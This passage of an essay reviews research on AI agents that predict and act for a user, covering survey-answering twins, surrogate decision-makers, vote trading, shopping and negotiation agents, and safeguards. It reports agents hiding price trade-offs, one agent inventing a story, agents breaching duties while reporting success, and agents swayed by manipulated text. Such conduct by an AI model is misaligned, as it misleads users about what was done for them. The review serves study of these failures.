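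Agents built from interviews can also fail to predict a person's product choices. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers in depth about how they worked and built an agent for each. The agents' ratings of new AI product ideas had a realistic spread, but they didn't match those of the individual workers they represented.

The studies also score answers differently. Park and colleagues count a survey answer as right only if it matches exactly, while the Columbia measure gives credit for close answers, so a cautious answer near the middle of the scale rarely scores badly. The original interview study also reported high correlations, but it calculated them across all of one person's answers. A twin can do well on that measure by giving higher ratings to the things almost everyone rates higher. The Columbia team calculated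 its correlations across people for one question at a time, so a twin can't do well by making the same prediction for everyone.

The topic of Dana's interview therefore matters at least as much as its length. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the interview twins' score fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so they kept about three quarters of their gain over demographics. Half an hour on taxes, borrowing and public services would probably help her agent more with ballot measures than two hours on her life story, though neither would help it much with choosing a washing machine.

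### What newer models add

Most of these tests used models that are now at least a year old. The Columbia team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1. The team's best result, a correlation of 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to the minimum.

Park and colleagues provide better evidence about the models of late 2026, because they tested GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same people. The newer model was more accurate on the General Social Survey by about four percentage points. But it gained almost exactly as much when it had only demographics as when it had the interview and survey answers, so the improvement didn't come from making better use of personal information. GPT-4o's answers also varied more from one run to the next, and once the researchers corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the two models'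 accuracy on this survey.

Fine-tuning has given mixed results. In the interview study, a smaller open model improved from 69.0% to 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other teams had fine-tuned on people's answers, and both recovered less of people's stable views on particular questions than before fine-tuning. They also tested a model trained on 170 social science experiments, one version of which explained 7.6% of the variation in those experiments but 0.7% in 40 new ones. A fund that has already polled thousands of investors about a proposal could use fine-tuning to predict how the rest would vote. Fine-tuning is less likely to help Dana's agent with a measure nobody has voted on yet.

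Newer models give consistent answers when a question is repeated. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 models on the same 30 simulated people, 20 times each. By a standard measure of reliability, 23 of the models were at least as consistent as real people who take a survey twice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most consistent. A twin may still give the same wrong answer every time, so Dana can't check her agent by asking it the same question again.

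Low error can be misleading in the same way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to the typical score, so they did badly on anyone unusually high or low on a trait. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

### Twins that are more consistent than people

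A mirroring agent is supposed to reproduce its principal's inconsistencies, but twins often fail to do so. In the mega-study, twins chose the rational answer more often than people did. The twins also didn't show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is added to the menu. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default in a classic experiment, but not in a new one. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of the classic experiment.

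Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in the economic games, where twins came closer than people to the choices that earn the most money. Interviews and surveys did not reduce this difference. A twin of Dana might therefore give the same answer to two wordings of an emissions proposal when she would give different ones. An agent that used the twin to check whether her preferences are consistent could wrongly conclude that they are.

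Twins also represent some people better than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that surveys of twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), which presents results from the same study, shows that the simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

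Some of these gaps may reflect differences in how consistently people answer. When given only demographics, the twins in the interview study were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the gap to 5.2 points, and those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

### How well relatives do

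When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies that had tested such predictions. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their stand-ins guessed those answers correctly 68% of the time. Stand-ins the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would appoint, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

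Generic predictions of patients' wishes are also hard to beat. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that the most common choice among elderly patients predicted an individual's wishes about life-sustaining treatment as well as the stand-in the patient had chosen to make decisions for them. In a trial of about 400 older patients published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues had some patients write down their wishes and discuss them with their stand-ins, but this didn't make the stand-ins' predictions significantly more accurate. Relatives also tend to assume that the patient wants what they would want themselves, much as twins drift towards the generic model.

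Patients themselves sometimes change their preferences. In a 2014 review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in most studies, more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care when asked again. Some of the relatives' errors may therefore come from changes that nobody could have predicted.

These findings led Annette Rid and David Wendler to propose a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a survey of many people about treatment, together with facts such as a patient's age, sex and religion, to estimate what she would choose. Critics object that this treats her as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons, even if the prediction is right. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's own writing and earlier treatment decisions. This would answer the objection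 if the model captured her reasons. The twin studies suggest that this depends on whether the material covers similar choices, and a patient's emails about work and family may contain almost nothing about ventilators.

The relatives' 68% can't be compared directly with the twins' scores because the questions and the number of possible answers differ, but it does show that human stand-ins are less accurate than many people would expect. Accuracy also isn't the only reason for choosing a relative. In two large American studies of elderly and seriously ill patients, which Christina Puchalski and colleagues analysed in 2000, most patients said that if they lost the ability to decide about resuscitation, they would rather have their family and doctor decide than have their own stated preferences followed. They wanted people they trusted to decide on their behalf, and a machine that predicted their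 answers more accurately wouldn't have given them that.

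## Do AI delegates stay faithful when they act?

An agent that predicts Dana's answers correctly can still act against them, and she usually won't be there to notice. Before it votes or places an order, it reads text that other people wrote, uses other information it has about her and may have to bargain with other agents. Any of these can lead it to act against her wishes. So can its model's bias toward certain opinions, as happened with the MIT team's trustees.

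### Agents that speak for absent users

*Habermolt* reports on a public platform where agents join group discussions while their users are away. An agent first interviews its user and keeps a memory file about her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows her views well enough. It writes a short opinion in her name, may draft a joint statement, and ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. If someone adds a statement later, the platform puts it in the middle of her ranking until her agent next looks at it. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, about 15 per agent.

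The researchers measured how similar in meaning the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, although almost all of those agents had substantial memory files. Agents that users hosted themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't specific to one model. Longer memory files didn't make the opinions more varied either.

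This suggests that agents working from memory fall back on what the model would say about the topic, much as digital twins drift towards a generic answer. But the comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views. Varied opinions can also be wrong. Two of the platform's builders, Low and Duys (2026), acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that the interview itself influences the views people express. They give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

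### Corrections that could mean two things

Users can edit anything their agents write. A weekly email also shows each user the recent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent her. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform had ever revised one. Most of the other 83 probably never checked, though they may have been satisfied. Low and Duys think people won't check an agent when the outcome doesn't affect them.

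When someone corrects an opinion their agent wrote, the platform can't tell whether the agent misunderstood them or they changed their mind. Suppose Dana's agent wrote in March that she opposes public borrowing, and in June she edits this to say she supports it. If the agent misunderstood her, it has probably made the same mistake in other discussions, so it should correct those and rely less on its picture of her. If she changed her mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement, the March opinion was accurate when the agent wrote it, and only later ones need to change.

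The researchers suggest asking the user which it was when she makes the edit. That would work for Dana's views on borrowing, though someone who never had a settled view may not know the answer. The platform's second gap is that a correction to the memory file affects only future opinions. Dana would have to find and fix the old ones herself, so a more active agent leaves her with more work.

### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

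An agent may also know too much about its principal. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments in which agents built on 13 language models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each made the same request, for example by saying they had a meeting in Chicago, and each agent chose from the same 200 options at the same prices. The agents could look up facts about the user or read the user's emails.

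Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, with an average gap of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Most of the gap came from steering wealthy users towards more expensive options. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, knowing about the user raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users.

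A gap of this kind doesn't prove that the agent served anyone badly, because wealthy travellers may prefer a more comfortable seat. The evidence is clearer when users ask for the cheapest flight, because the gap should then be zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone with that much money. A maximum price in dollars is less ambiguous, and setting one nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

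Hiding the user's financial information cut the flight gap to under about $20. Hiding other facts didn't help, and hiding the user's job widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. Limiting how many emails a model could read could also widen the gap. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails, it almost always opened the two about money.

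These were single requests from invented people, so the size of the effect in real use is uncertain. But the experiment separates two kinds of evidence that an agent could easily confuse. Dana asked for the cheapest decent appliance and then exchanged it for a more expensive one, which gives her agent some reason to doubt her instruction next time. An email about her pension doesn't show how much she wants to spend, only how much she could afford.

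### Knowing how much a vote matters

The Stanford class in *Training AI to Govern for Us* then put its thirty agents into a simulated legislature. The agents voted on the three real shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could pay others to change their votes, and the software enforced any deal. Students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene.

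One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, as he would have wanted. Another reversed its vote on the proposal its student cared about most and gave no clear justification. A third voted against its student's preferences every time. Many agents paid other agents that already agreed with them.

The third agent's failure may have had little to do with the legislature, because the agents had matched only 62% of their students' votes a week earlier. If each had a 38% chance of being wrong on any proposal, about 5% would be wrong on all three (0.38³), or one or two agents in a class of thirty. The student whose agent reversed itself on her main issue suspected that she had trained it on what she believed but not how strongly, so it had no reason to resist pressure.

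Suppose Dana supports three proposals, and winning them is worth 10, 3 and 2 to her. Another agent offers to support the second and third if her agent will oppose the first. If her agent knows only which way she would vote, it counts two wins for one loss and accepts. If those votes decide the results, she gains 5 and loses 10. Her yes and no votes don't show how much each proposal matters to her, but her agent could ask whether she would rather win the first or both of the others. She would choose the first, so the agent would know to refuse the trade.

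The class ran the simulation only once, on a small model, with tokens that were worth nothing outside the game. The simulation identifies something agents need to know, but it can't show how often they would betray their principals when the stakes are real.

### Text that changes the agent's vote

Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to set out his views on how companies should be run. He then gave his AI agent a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI business. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given. When he manipulated the proposal's text without changing what it asked Microsoft to do, the agent recommended voting yes.

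Hall's preferences were the same both times, so the inconsistency came from the agent. The evidence is limited to one proposal and one model from 2025, and Hall notes that advanced models often detect such manipulation. But whoever writes a proposal has a strong interest in how agents read it and can privately test many versions before publishing one, so an agent that fails only occasionally could still fail on the version that reaches Dana.

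Shopping agents can be influenced too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed prices, ratings and persuasive messages on a shopping site and found that agents' choices shifted substantially. The study covered 17 agents and more than 80,000 experiments, according to MIT Media Lab. A lower price is a good reason to choose a product, but a persuasive message often isn't. An agent that responds to such messages adds its own framing effects to any that Dana already has.

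### Negotiating for someone else

The best evidence in favour of AI delegates is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company, which makes Claude, let 69 employees trade their belongings through agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods.

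Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They rated the deals close to 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average 4, but the other answers were positive too. Some results were odd. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which suited his taste but not his needs. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving house.

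People who delegate a discussion to an agent are often satisfied too. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. Their preference for taking part themselves had almost nothing to do with how accurately they felt represented. Some missed having a say during the discussion, and one felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" hers.

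Project Deal was a gentle test because its participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents in 1,764 simulated negotiations over things like refunds, bills and deposits. The other side used seven different tactics, and the principal (the person the agent acts for) could refuse consent or tighten the agent's instructions partway through. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, so an agent can close a deal and report success after failing the principal. The breach rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Simple rule-based programs succeeded without a breach 92% of the time, so the task was possible. They also showed that a single sentence revealing the principal's limit wiped out everything the agent had gained by negotiating.

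### Whether people notice a poor deal

Anthropic also tested, without telling participants, whether people can tell when their agent has served them badly. It ran the market four times in parallel, and only one version counted. In two of the others, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus got better results than Haiku, completing about two more deals per person. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences matter because the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

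People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that favorable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time. These people saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas an ordinary user would see only that her bicycle sold for $38 and would have no reason to suspect that it could have sold for $65.

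Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has served its principal well. Ellis and Huang asked people which agent they wanted to act for them and found that people are also poor judges beforehand. To detect a poor deal, Dana would need a comparison, such as what similar items sold for or what a second agent would have done.

### AI in shareholder voting today

Companies already use AI in shareholder voting, but mainly to advise professionals. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's replacement for proxy advisers, Proxy IQ, analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. The AI's principal here is the portfolio manager, and an investor such as Dana may never have told the manager what she wants.

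Hall tried a similar system by instructing an AI to follow the principles of ISS, one of the two dominant proxy advisers. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes to the instructions noticeably shifted the result, so whoever writes them decides some of the votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes a test in which agents' votes largely matched the real outcomes of 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs (online organisations whose members vote on how to run them). But an agent that always matches the outcome represents the median voter, and would vote wrongly for every member on the losing side.

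The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, has been cautious about automatic voting by AI. Brian Daly, one of its directors, said in January 2026 that advisers could use AI to help them decide how to vote, but that models that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

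Individual investors are getting more say in shareholder votes, mostly through simpler tools. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 507,000 people had chosen a voting policy from Vanguard's menu by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. SEC guidance in December supported such menus and also allowed what the SEC calls mirror voting, in which a fund votes in the same proportions as other shareholders rather than following its own investors' views.

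Other programmes let people who own shares directly give a standing instruction for how to vote them. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, describes versions at Tesla and Goldman Sachs that always vote as the board recommends. Small shareholders vote about 30% of their shares and institutions about 77%, so these programmes could change results. Critics object that people can't base the instruction on their own priorities, such as climate protection. In October, SEC staff said that a programme could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations instead, subject to some conditions. That might eventually allow a personal agent like Dana's to supply the recommendations, but none of these programmes yet uses an agent that has learned one investor's preferences.

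### Limits on what the agent may do

The simplest safeguard is to give an agent less freedom where a mistake would cost more or be harder to undo. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, describes an investor who asked his assistant to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who runs an organisation that promotes AI governance, points out that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure. For Dana, the limits might look like this:

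| Action | Can she undo it? | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder groceries | Mostly | Act within a weekly budget, then report |
| Buy a washing machine | At a cost | Ask first and show the cheapest alternative |
| Vote on a familiar issue | Usually, until the meeting | Vote early and tell her |
| Vote on the seventh emissions proposal | Usually, until the meeting | Ask first, because her record conflicts |
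| Reveal her finances or her highest price | No | Ask every time |

Limits work best as numbers, since the price cap in *Et Tu, Brute?* had more effect than the word "cheapest". They should also cover total spending, because a limit of $50 per transaction wouldn't stop a money pump that charges $20 a swap. Software can enforce a budget whatever the model decides, but this doesn't make the agent bargain well. Liu tried better instructions and a guard written in code on one model, and neither made faithful results much more common.

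Confirmation helps only if the request contains what Dana needs to judge it. In one test, Priyanshu and colleagues saw an agent recommend a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 economy ticket was available. A request to approve the $601 ticket would look reasonable unless it also listed the $91 one. People also stop reading requests that arrive too often, so the agent should save them for decisions that are costly or unclear. It shouldn't treat silence as approval, because few Habermolt users ever corrected anything.

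### Records and tests

A record of what the agent did lets Dana find mistakes later. Vogel reports that when executives rehearsed a crisis at an imaginary company, the company's records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done. She also cites a public list of 59 incidents involving AI agents. Half took at least 70 days to be discovered, and security controls detected only 11.

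A model can give a plausible reason for a decision and leave out the one that mattered, as the agents that recommended more expensive flights usually did. So besides the agent's own explanation, a useful record would list which documents the agent read, which options it rejected and which of Dana's preferences it relied on. If she corrected a preference, the agent could find every earlier decision that depended on it. Habermolt's agents can't do this because they have only a single block of text.

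Before relying on her agent, Dana can also test it by changing something that shouldn't matter. She could run the same request with and without her financial emails, or give the agent the same proposal worded two ways. Hall recommends that AI companies build in the second test and warn users when a small change in wording reverses a recommendation.

Checking whether an agent's recommendations come from preferences like Dana's is harder. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) shows that an agent can make the right recommendations for the wrong reasons if it misinterprets the options. Suppose Dana ranks washing machine A above B and B above C. Her agent recommends A whenever A is on the list, and B from a list of B and C, just as she would. But the agent may rank C first and never consider it, because it misreads C's product page. If the shop fixed the page, the agent would start buying C.

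Kops and Tsakas prove that someone can work out an agent's whole ranking if its recommendations pass three checks:

- Its choices between pairs contain no cycle.
- If it picks an option from both a long list and a short one, it also picks it from any list in between.
- Lists that contain only one option each lead to different recommendations.

Dana's agent fails the third check. If she offers it only B, it recommends B, but if she offers it only C, it still recommends B. The full test covers every possible list, which is 7 lists for three machines and 1,023 for ten. The test also assumes that the agent's ranking stays fixed, so Dana would have to repeat some lists in different words to check this.

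An agent can pass all three checks only if it ranks the options consistently. If Dana's own preferences among the machines form a cycle, any agent that passes and reads the options correctly must disagree with her about at least one pair. She can use the test to find any such pair and decide whether to accept the agent's choice.
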